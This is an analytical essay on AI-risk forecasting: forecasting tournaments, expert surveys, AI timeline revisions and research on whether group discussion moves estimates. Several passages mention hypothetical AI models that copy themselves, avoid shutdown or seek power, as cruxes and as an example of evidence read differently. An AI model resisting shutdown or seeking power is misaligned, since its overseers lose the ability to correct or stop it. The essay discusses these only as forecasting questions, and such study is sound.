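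This is similar to the pattern in the 2023 collaboration, but the two projects are not independent. FRI ran both, considered ideas from the interviews when choosing cruxes for the collaboration, and recruited superforecasters from the XPT for both. The experts in *Conditional Trees* were mostly worried about AI while the superforecasters were not, so we can't tell from the results whether the two groups preferred different questions because of their professions or their existing views.

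### What would settle a crux

Many developments in AI resemble these cruxes without resolving them. The table gives some examples.

| Crux | What would resemble a "yes" | What a "yes" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous abilities | AI agents break out of a test and into another organisation's computers | An evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities |
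| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | A company pauses training or delays a release | Developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million, after it shows one of seven listed behaviours |
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | A company announces a major new proof | A panel agrees that AI supplied the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem |
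| The American government requires testing | Companies agree to test their models voluntarily | The government implements a regulation that makes testing compulsory |
| Countries create an AI safety organisation | The United States and China begin talks | Both join an organisation with a budget of at least $20 million that checks compliance with AI standards, and whose leaders understand existential risk in the view of alignment experts |

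METR's measurements of how long a software task AI models can complete do not resolve the evaluation crux, however long the tasks get, because they do not show whether a model can copy itself or avoid shutdown. A laboratory test counts only if it closely simulates real-world conditions. FRI's criteria also do not fully specify what avoiding shutdown means. Keeping spare copies on rented servers might be enough, or a model might have to break into secure computers and hide there.

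A "yes" could come at any time, but a final "no" can't come until the end of 2030, and most of the convergence FRI expected from this crux depends on a "no". The power-seeking crux requires less of the AI, since a single autonomous cyberattack would be enough if the developers then tried to disable the system. But a "yes" would only raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Forecasters may also disagree about what an evaluation result means. In a pilot survey with FRI, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how quickly AI would progress, and how it would affect society, if evaluations produced various hypothetical results. Asking in advance makes it harder for people to dismiss a surprising result afterwards as unimportant.

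Researchers will have to survey the same forecasters again to find out whether they change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this as their questions begin to resolve in 2030. FRI had not asked XPT participants beforehand how a model like GPT-4 would affect their estimates, so those who kept their forecasts after it came out were not contradicting an earlier answer.

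In the 2023 collaboration, every concerned participant who answered the ten-minute policy question said they would be less worried if the American government adopted at least four of the twelve proposals. Three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project because they expected a stronger policy response, although the government had not yet met that condition. If people respond to partial evidence like this, some of the expected change may happen long before a crux formally resolves. Researchers who ask for estimates only before and after the resolution could then wrongly conclude that someone who had already updated had refused to.

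## Do timeline estimates move with arguments or with events?

In the 2023 project, participants named events that would change their estimates of risk, but most of the questions about whether those events happen stay open until 2030. Timeline estimates can already be studied, because forecasters have for the past decade been predicting the year human-level AI will arrive, a period that included organised debates and the release of ChatGPT and its successors.

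### Dates under discussion

By the end of the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that an AI system would have FRI's long list of abilities by 2060. The superforecasters' dates converged during the tournament while the AI experts' dates spread out, but we can't tell from this whether either group's median moved.

The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on what FRI asked about. Despite that date, they gave only a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, and a 3.75% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year by then.

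Another result suggests why arguing over details might not change such estimates. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a model that estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. FRI asked the superforecasters for some of the inputs, such as the future price of computing and the largest sum anyone would spend on training. With those inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, roughly nine times the 3.75% the superforecasters gave directly. They may have distrusted the model. Whatever the reason, persuading them that computing would get cheaper faster might not have changed their direct estimate.

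The 2023 collaboration did no better at producing agreement. Its two camps ended with median dates of 2045 and 2450 for AI displacing humans.

### Researchers' dates before and after ChatGPT

The AI Impacts surveys involve no discussion, so they show how timeline estimates change when researchers rely only on the news and their own reading. The table gives the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2019 figure comes from the researchers Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time.

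| Survey | Median year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The even-odds date for human-level AI hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between one round and the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two rounds. The passage of time cannot explain the shift, because a forecaster who learns only that human-level AI has not arrived should move the date later. For example, someone who thinks it has a 3% chance of arriving each year will always put the even-odds date about 23 years ahead, so the date moves a year later every year.

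The surveys asked different people, each of whom answered once, so part of the drop may come from who replied. Question wording also has effects as large as the drop. The 2023 respondents gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The forecasting group AI Futures Project treats this kind of inconsistency as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the subject. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post introducing its new forecasting model, the group uses the inconsistency to argue that forecasters should work out dates for themselves.

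The same post cites a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can make predictions, which put an even chance on AGI by 2030. That date is 12 years before the latest AI Impacts median, though the definitions differ. Metaculus users can revise their forecasts whenever they like, so their median can change within days of news. But users also come and go, so it is hard to know whether a change in the median means that regular users changed their minds or that newcomers made different forecasts.

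### The same panel nine months later

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. The experts include computer scientists, people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists give written reasons for their answers, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of them. FRI publishes the forecasts and an analysis of the reasons, so members can look up what the others think. But LEAP is a survey rather than a debate, and members can keep answering without ever reading what FRI publishes.

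In the eighth wave (April 20 to May 11, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave for the first time. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

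Those averages don't show that people moved in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. The same nine months of news made some people expect more of AI and others less, which suggests that they interpreted it differently.

FRI reports a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. It did not ask for a year in the first wave, so there is no earlier date to compare these with. FRI defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and then gave the year, assuming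 that this happened.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a 62.5% chance under that assumption, which puts the overall even-odds date at around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

The question also asks when other panelists will agree, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 might give a later date because they think colleagues will take years to admit it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects to LEAP questions that ask what other members will say. A reader replied that researchers sometimes use such questions to get more honest answers. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how much later the dates are because of this wording.

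The median expert forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% success. During the survey, with over seven months of the year left, METR found that a new model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. FRI could measure how far one surprising result moves these longer forecasts by asking the same people again.

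### A model that its makers took apart

The AI Futures Project provides the best documented case of arguments changing timeline estimates, because its members publish their forecasts together with their reasons for changing them. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and develop superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its authors include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who was one of the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had seen no good scenarios that tried to follow events through to the end.

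The team forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose. A Superhuman AI Researcher would make the company's human researchers unnecessary as well. The team defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work.

| Revision | Median before and after | Main causes the team gives | Type of cause |
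|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland, AGI: 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down | Changed model, new data |
| November 2025 | Lifland, AGI: 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a rebuilt model | Changed model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder: late 2029 to mid-2028; Lifland: early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster progress on METR's tasks, and an impressive new model | New data |
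| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder: mid-2028 to November 2027; Lifland: mid-2030 to January 2030 | New ways of extrapolating, and a comparison of events with *AI 2027* | Changed model, new data |
| November 2026 | Lifland, Superhuman AI Researcher: about 2030 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | New data |

The strongest evidence for argument comes from the second half of 2025, when the team rebuilt its model. With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five years to these changes:

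- about two years because AI now speeds up research less on the way to full automation
- about one year because the team expects slower growth in computing power and staff
- about one year because the new model includes the computing power that experiments need
- about one year from other revised settings, of which 0.6 years reflects slower progress on METR's tasks than the team had expected

New measurements therefore account for only 0.6 of the five years by the team's own count. Most of the rest came from thinking again about how AI research works. The old model had implicitly assumed that discoveries never get harder to make, so that doubling the research effort would double the rate of progress for good. The team hadn't realised that it was assuming this. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the meantime. (The gap is 3.25 years instead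 of five if the comparison uses a version of the old model in which the length of task AI can do grows at a steady exponential rate.)

Kokotajlo changed his date mostly on the basis of a model that conflicted with his intuition that full automation of coding was less than five years away. He wrote in December 2025 that this intuition was probably mistaken. Few participants in the studies described so far have reported trusting a calculation over their own intuition.

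### What the outside critic changed

Most of the arguments had come from within the AI 2027 team. Its best-known outside critic is the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who examined the first model's structure and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Among other objections, titotal argued that there was very little evidence for letting AI's abilities grow faster than exponentially in the model, and that a graph the team had circulated did not represent the model's typical output.

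Lifland at first replied that the criticisms were not strong enough to move the team's median significantly, but later added a note saying that the resulting changes plausibly would. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team estimates that the main correction made its forecast about nine months later, and says it paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Some of titotal's other points helped the team build the new model, so nine months may understate the critic's influence. The published breakdown of the five years does not credit any of them to titotal.

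Even a nine-month shift is large for one critic's argument. The criticism worked because it addressed specific steps in a written calculation, and the date changed once the team accepted that a step was wrong. The XPT superforecasters had no such calculation behind their dates, so an opponent could persuade them about hardware prices without changing those dates. But the AI Futures Project is unusual in paying people to find its errors, and its openness to argument is little evidence of how open the typical researcher is.

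### What new data changed

In December 2025 Kokotajlo also said what would make him move his dates earlier, including benchmark trends continuing at their current pace, though he thought they would more likely slow within a year or two. The trends continued, and in April he moved his date for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. He responded to evidence he had named in advance, as someone with a considered estimate should.

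He was less consistent about some private information. He expected it to move his dates earlier once he learned more, but he left his median unchanged and planned to revise it later. Like the sceptic in the 2023 collaboration who expected a forecast to rise, he should have moved part of the way at once.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) list the causes of the April revision. METR had published updated measurements, and the length of tasks AI could do was doubling faster than the team had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one, because he was impressed when he used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That was a judgement about what the measurements meant. If task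 length doubles every four months, this change alone brings his date forward by about six months, or a third of his revision.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Kokotajlo used the comparison to move his August date one month earlier.

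The rest of the August revision came mainly from two new methods, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates close to the one based on METR's tasks, which made the team somewhat more confident, though the authors acknowledge in a note that they may have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed their existing views. The team also decided that its dates would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Members had not agreed on this before, so small differences between the August dates and earlier ones may not mean much.

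The largest single change came in November. METR had investigated Anthropic with access to internal information and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November.

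They responded by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by as much as METR estimated. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35–65%.

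Discarding the futures that don't match the evidence is a sound way to update if the model describes the remaining ones well, but a model whose predictions have just been badly wrong may be wrong about those too. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's estimate because, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted some of the key findings.

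### When events supply the arguments

By the team's account, reasoning and data moved its dates by similar amounts, in opposite directions. During 2025, Lifland moved his AGI date later by four years. Two of those years came from the rebuilt model and two from a mixture of corrections and METR's trial. He then moved his date for an Automated Coder earlier by about a year and a half in April 2026, and his date for a Superhuman AI Researcher earlier by about three years in November. The conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys had no one arguing with them, and their one large shift came after ChatGPT's release.

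Sorting revisions by whether arguments or events caused them relies on forecasters' explanations, and observers do not always agree on the cause. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing *AI 2027*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Lifland credits the move largely to the team's model, while Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, attributes it to events after publication. Newspaper reports on the later revisions contained substantial errors, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

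A forecaster who revises a timeline soon after a major release may have changed it mostly for other reasons, though readers tend to assume that the release was responsible. One reader of a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspected the writer of reading too much into GPT-5. The writer replied that most of the change had other causes and that the release was just an occasion to write up the year's updates.

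METR's report on Anthropic was both an event and a long argument about how to measure the pace of research and how much of the change in pace to credit to AI. Employees of AI companies had been making similar claims for months. In April the AI Futures Project gave those claims only a little weight, partly because many other researchers expected slower progress. In November it moved its forecast dates by years when METR, an outside evaluator, reached a similar conclusion from inside the company.

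In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi argues that many people who changed their timelines after the report were correcting for having failed to believe the companies earlier. He made only minor changes because he had already accepted most of what METR found, and he still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. The report moved Lifland's estimate by about three years and Zvi's hardly at all, largely because they had disagreed beforehand about whether to trust Anthropic's account of its own work.

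## Do other kinds of group discussion move estimates more?

Months of organised debate in the XPT and the 2023 collaboration hardly changed estimates of AI risk. Whether that is unusual depends on how much other groups change their estimates after discussion. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with questions whose answers they could check.

### How Delphi and IDEA work

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early experiment with the Delphi method in 1963. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the method's core principles are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Some organisers fix the number of rounds in advance, and others continue until the answers stop changing. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a famous professor's guess carries no extra weight, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

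The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi in which the experts talk to each other:

1. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two.
2. The experts look at each other's answers and discuss them.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
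4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. The experts do not have to agree at the end.

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that a certain kind of cyberattack will succeed this year.

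| Expert | First estimate | What the expert learns from the others | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | A similar attack succeeded last year | 6% |
| B | 5% | Nothing new | 5% |
| C | 10% | Nothing new | 10% |
| D | 20% | Most companies have fixed the weakness D had in mind | 14% |
| E | 60% | The question excludes minor attacks, which E had counted | 15% |

The range shrinks from 58 percentage points to 10 and the mean falls from 19.4% to 10%, but the median stays at 10%. Most of the narrowing comes from E, who had misread the question. The experts who moved in this example had learned something, but their second estimates could have been the same if they had moved towards the middle only because they disliked being outliers. A narrower range therefore does not show that a panel has become more accurate.

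### Questions with answers people can check

In most experiments, Delphi panels become more accurate. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the evidence and found that Delphi groups beat the combined answers of people who had not interacted in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. One explanation is that people who know the answer keep their estimates, while those who are guessing move towards them. This works only if some panelists know more than others, which is hard to establish for questions about human extinction.

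Even a minute of conversation can make estimates more accurate. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas and colleagues asked a live crowd of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, agreed on answers in groups of five, and then answered alone again. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual first answers.

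Group size may matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work suggesting that small groups are more likely than large ones to reach the truth, depending on how biased their members are. This gives some support to the XPT participant who wanted teams of three to five instead of about a dozen.

The organisers of the Good Judgment Project, including the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, randomly assigned some volunteers to forecast world events alone and others to work in online teams. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the teams were on average 23% more accurate in the first year. The organisers then put the best forecasters, the first "superforecasters", into teams of their own, and they became about 50% more accurate. The first result is better evidence that discussion helps, because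 the superforecasters also had more practice and better teammates in their second year.

Seeing other people's answers, as Delphi participants do, can also narrow the range of estimates without making the group more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues, in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), had 144 students estimate facts about Switzerland, such as crime figures, five times in a row. Some students saw other people's estimates between attempts, and a control group did not. Among those who saw them, the estimates converged and people became more confident, but the group's error did not fall.

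The students saw numbers without reasons, while the groups in Navajas's experiment could explain their answers to each other. That may account for some of the difference, but numbers alone have helped in other experiments.

### When like-minded people talk

Discussion can also push groups further apart. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) studied 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, a pattern researchers call group polarisation. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

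The same effect could have occurred in the XPT's second stage, when the superforecasters and the experts worked in separate teams. But like-minded groups do not always become more extreme. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that the two parties' supporters tend to answer differently. Participants then saw estimates from others in their own party and could revise their answers. Their answers became more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together.

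Those questions had correct answers, while the Colorado groups discussed what the government should do. The probability of extinction from AI has something in common with both. It is a factual question, but nobody can look up the answer, and people's estimates may be tied to their opinions on regulation or the AI industry.

Forecasting itself may make people's opinions more moderate. Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes, in *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2019), found that people who had taken part in a forecasting tournament held more moderate political attitudes than a comparison group, and also saw their political opponents as more moderate. The study measured attitudes, so it cannot show whether opponents' forecasts converged.

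### Scholars who test their theories together

Academic disputes are more like the argument about AI than general-knowledge questions are, because the participants have often defended their positions for years. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of them replied. Of those who replied, 34% reported a change in beliefs, which is only about ten people.

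Even the ten are hard to interpret. The survey asked whether "either of you" had changed, so some respondents may have been describing their adversary. Five scholars complained that their adversary had not changed position enough given the evidence, but nobody said the results favoured the other side. Isch, Tetlock and Clark did not measure beliefs before and after the projects, and they heard only from people whose projects had finished or nearly finished. Scholars who gave up on a collaboration may have been less willing to change their minds.

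One of the neutral arbiters who helped run these collaborations said, "I don't think I have seen anybody entirely change their mind", and added that the results had not justified such a change because both sides had usually exaggerated. Many collaborations ended with a better idea of when each theory applies, since two theories in psychology, for example, can each be right under different conditions. Forecasters cannot settle a disagreement about extinction by 2100 that way, because extinction will either happen by then or not, but they can agree on which conditions would make it more likely.

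Most respondents liked the experience, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, though nine of them had reservations. Participants can therefore find an adversarial collaboration worthwhile even if their beliefs change little.

### Expert panels on AI risk

Researchers have recently used Delphi and IDEA to estimate specific risks from AI. In a pilot by Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help a criminal group create malware. The organisers told them the group would have a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts then considered five AI models of increasing ability, each defined by the hardest hacking exercise it could solve.

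For each model, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and give an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. They estimated that the AI models of the time would raise the chance of success to 30–35%, and that one that could solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%. These headline figures do not measure how far the discussion moved anyone's estimate.

Only seven experts answered every question, and their opinions differed widely. Murray and colleagues also excluded two participants' answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misunderstood the question. Discussion in IDEA has clearing up such misunderstandings as a main purpose, so five minutes may have been too short.

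A later SaferAI study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), took more time and covered more questions. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. They estimated how AI would affect ten parts of a ransomware attack, such as the number of attackers and the damage they cause, at five levels of AI ability. Between the two rounds of estimates, superforecasters led an online workshop where the experts discussed each other's estimates and reasons.

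The findings on this panel are more about how the experts differed than about how their estimates changed between rounds. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than probabilities did, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The experts' estimates of quantities also varied more when the AI was more capable.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. An expert whose best guess is far from those of peers with the same information should probably give a wider range of plausible values. For each expert, the team calculated the correlation between the width of this range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group as when they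 agreed with it. They may have had good reasons, since the group could be wrong, but the result shows that experts differ a great deal in how much weight they give to their peers' opinions.

Some of the answers look offhand. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline for attackers without AI and gave an estimate a third as high. Another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was. These experts had up to 50 estimates to make, a similar problem to that of the XPT participants who faced dozens of questions.

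The largest of these exercises is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the three-round Delphi study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of the panel's answers and other experts' anonymous comments, with summaries. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

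The panel estimated a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments take no additional measures. This is far higher than the XPT forecasts, partly because the panel's definition of a catastrophe included anything that caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the XPT's required the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

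The study reports one set of estimates for each risk, not one for each round, so it does not show how much the feedback changed them. If the estimates were stable, the survey form could be partly responsible. It filled in each expert's previous answers to save time, which made keeping them the easiest choice.

After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic harm. They disagreed more about risks with no past frequencies to estimate from, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The researchers suggest that adversarial collaboration may resolve disagreements that Delphi could not. But FRI had already tried this with AI risk in 2023, and most of the disagreement remained.

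### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The *AI 2027* team has also looked for common ground with two of its best-known opponents, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes what the two sides agree on.

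The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025. One author from each side attended, along with Nicholas Carlini, who later wrote the first draft. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Both sides thought AI could beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within ten years.

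Between the publication of *AI 2027* and the release of the statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, his co-author Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033, and Lifland's to 2035. The forecasters attribute these shifts to events and improvements to their model, not to the discussion. Kapoor and Narayanan give no date for strong AGI, though they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The two sides seem to have found that they already agreed about the near future, but their views of the longer term stayed far apart.

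Even the agreement about the near future may not have lasted. Both sides said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side thought this only slightly more likely than not. A year later, METR's report on Anthropic changed that side's forecasts far more than talking to opponents had.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives within a decade. The two sides are working on measurements that could distinguish between their predicted futures sooner.

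### Horizon, feedback and selection

The studies where discussion helped most differ from the AI studies in how soon people could learn the answer and in who the organisers chose to take part.

| Setting | When the answer is available | Did organisers choose people who disagreed? |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge groups | Immediately | No |
| Good Judgment Project teams | Usually within months | No |
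| Scholars' adversarial collaborations | When the joint study produces results | Usually |
| MIT's Delphi panel | By 2030 | No |
| XPT, main AI questions | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Not directly, but the two groups had different views |
| 2023 collaboration | 2100 | Yes |

Good Judgment Project teams forecast questions that resolved soon enough for members to see which of their colleagues had been right and listen to them more next time. The XPT participants could not do this for questions about extinction. Even the results of the short-range questions that have since resolved would not have helped them decide whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts more, because the two groups were about equally accurate.

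The way participants are selected affects how many simple mistakes a discussion can correct. An ordinary panel often includes someone like E in the example, who has misread the question, or A, who lacks a relevant fact. A few minutes of conversation can correct both. For the 2023 collaboration, FRI chose people who disagreed strongly and could explain why, so they probably made fewer such mistakes. The small changes in their estimates are therefore less surprising than they would be in an ordinary Delphi panel.

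Studies also measure convergence differently. Delphi researchers usually look at the spread of a whole panel, while FRI looked at the gap between two camps. Suppose three sceptics put a risk at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, and three worried experts put it at 10%, 20% and 40%. After a discussion, everyone adopts the median of their own camp, which is 0.2% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried experts. The range across the whole panel falls from 39.9 to 19.8 percentage points, but the gap between the camps' medians is still 19.8 points. The panel as a whole would have converged substantially even though neither camp had persuaded the other.

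## Why did the two camps not converge?

The 2023 collaboration ended with the two camps' medians still more than a hundredfold apart, although each side could list most of the other's arguments. Unfamiliarity with the opposing case is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed. Several other explanations remain, and researchers can test each one's predictions against the results.

### A theorem that says they should agree

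Robert Aumann proved that people cannot disagree if they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, have the same prior probabilities, and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

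The theorem works because a rational person's estimate is evidence. Suppose Anna and Ben both start by giving some event a 10% chance, or odds of 1:9. Each then sees a separate piece of private evidence. Anna's evidence multiplies her odds by nine, so she says 50%. Ben's divides his odds by four, so he says 2.7%. Since Anna knows where Ben started, she can work out from his answer how strong his evidence was, even if he never tells her what it was. She divides her odds by four and gets 1:4, or 20%. Ben multiplies his by nine and also gets 20%.

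Bostrom and colleagues report some scepticism about whether the theorem applies to real disagreements, particularly because it assumes identical priors. They add that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge, and that people often still disagree after thorough briefing and joint discussion. FRI's participants could learn each other's forecasts, so the lack of common knowledge was probably a small obstacle. More likely, they started from different priors or doubted each other's reasoning.

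### Why shared evidence leaves the gap in place

If the two camps start with different priors and interpret new evidence the same way, their estimates shift by the same amount in log-odds, so the log-odds gap between them doesn't change.

The shift in a person's log-odds is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if none is. If L(C) is the concerned forecaster's likelihood ratio and L(S) is the sceptic's, then:

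gap afterwards = gap before + log L(C) − log L(S)

When both people interpret the evidence the same way, the last two terms cancel. The two groups' starting medians were 0.1% for sceptics and 25% for concerned forecasters. Raising a sceptic from 0.1% to 25% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333, because the odds have to go from 1:999 to 1:3. The same evidence would raise a concerned forecaster from 25% to about 99%.

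| Evidence that both read alike | Sceptic | Concerned forecaster | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 | 5.81 |
| 333 times as likely if catastrophe is coming | 25% | 99.1% | 74.1 | 5.81 |
| Two independent pieces of that strength | 99.1% | 99.997% | 0.9 | 5.81 |
| 333 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 5.81 |

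The last two rows show that strong enough shared evidence can produce agreement for practical purposes, because it leaves both people almost certain of disaster or both almost certain of safety. No evidence that strong emerged during the eight-week project. With weaker evidence, the two camps could converge in log-odds only if they interpreted it differently or treated each other's opinions as evidence.

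The two camps can interpret the same evidence differently, which can bring their estimates closer together or push them further apart. If METR found the dangerous abilities described in FRI's evaluation crux, the median sceptic's odds would rise about tenfold while the concerned group's median would stay the same, narrowing the gap. As an example of how the gap can widen, Rosenberg and colleagues describe an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who already expects danger may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine an incident that only technically meets the definition.

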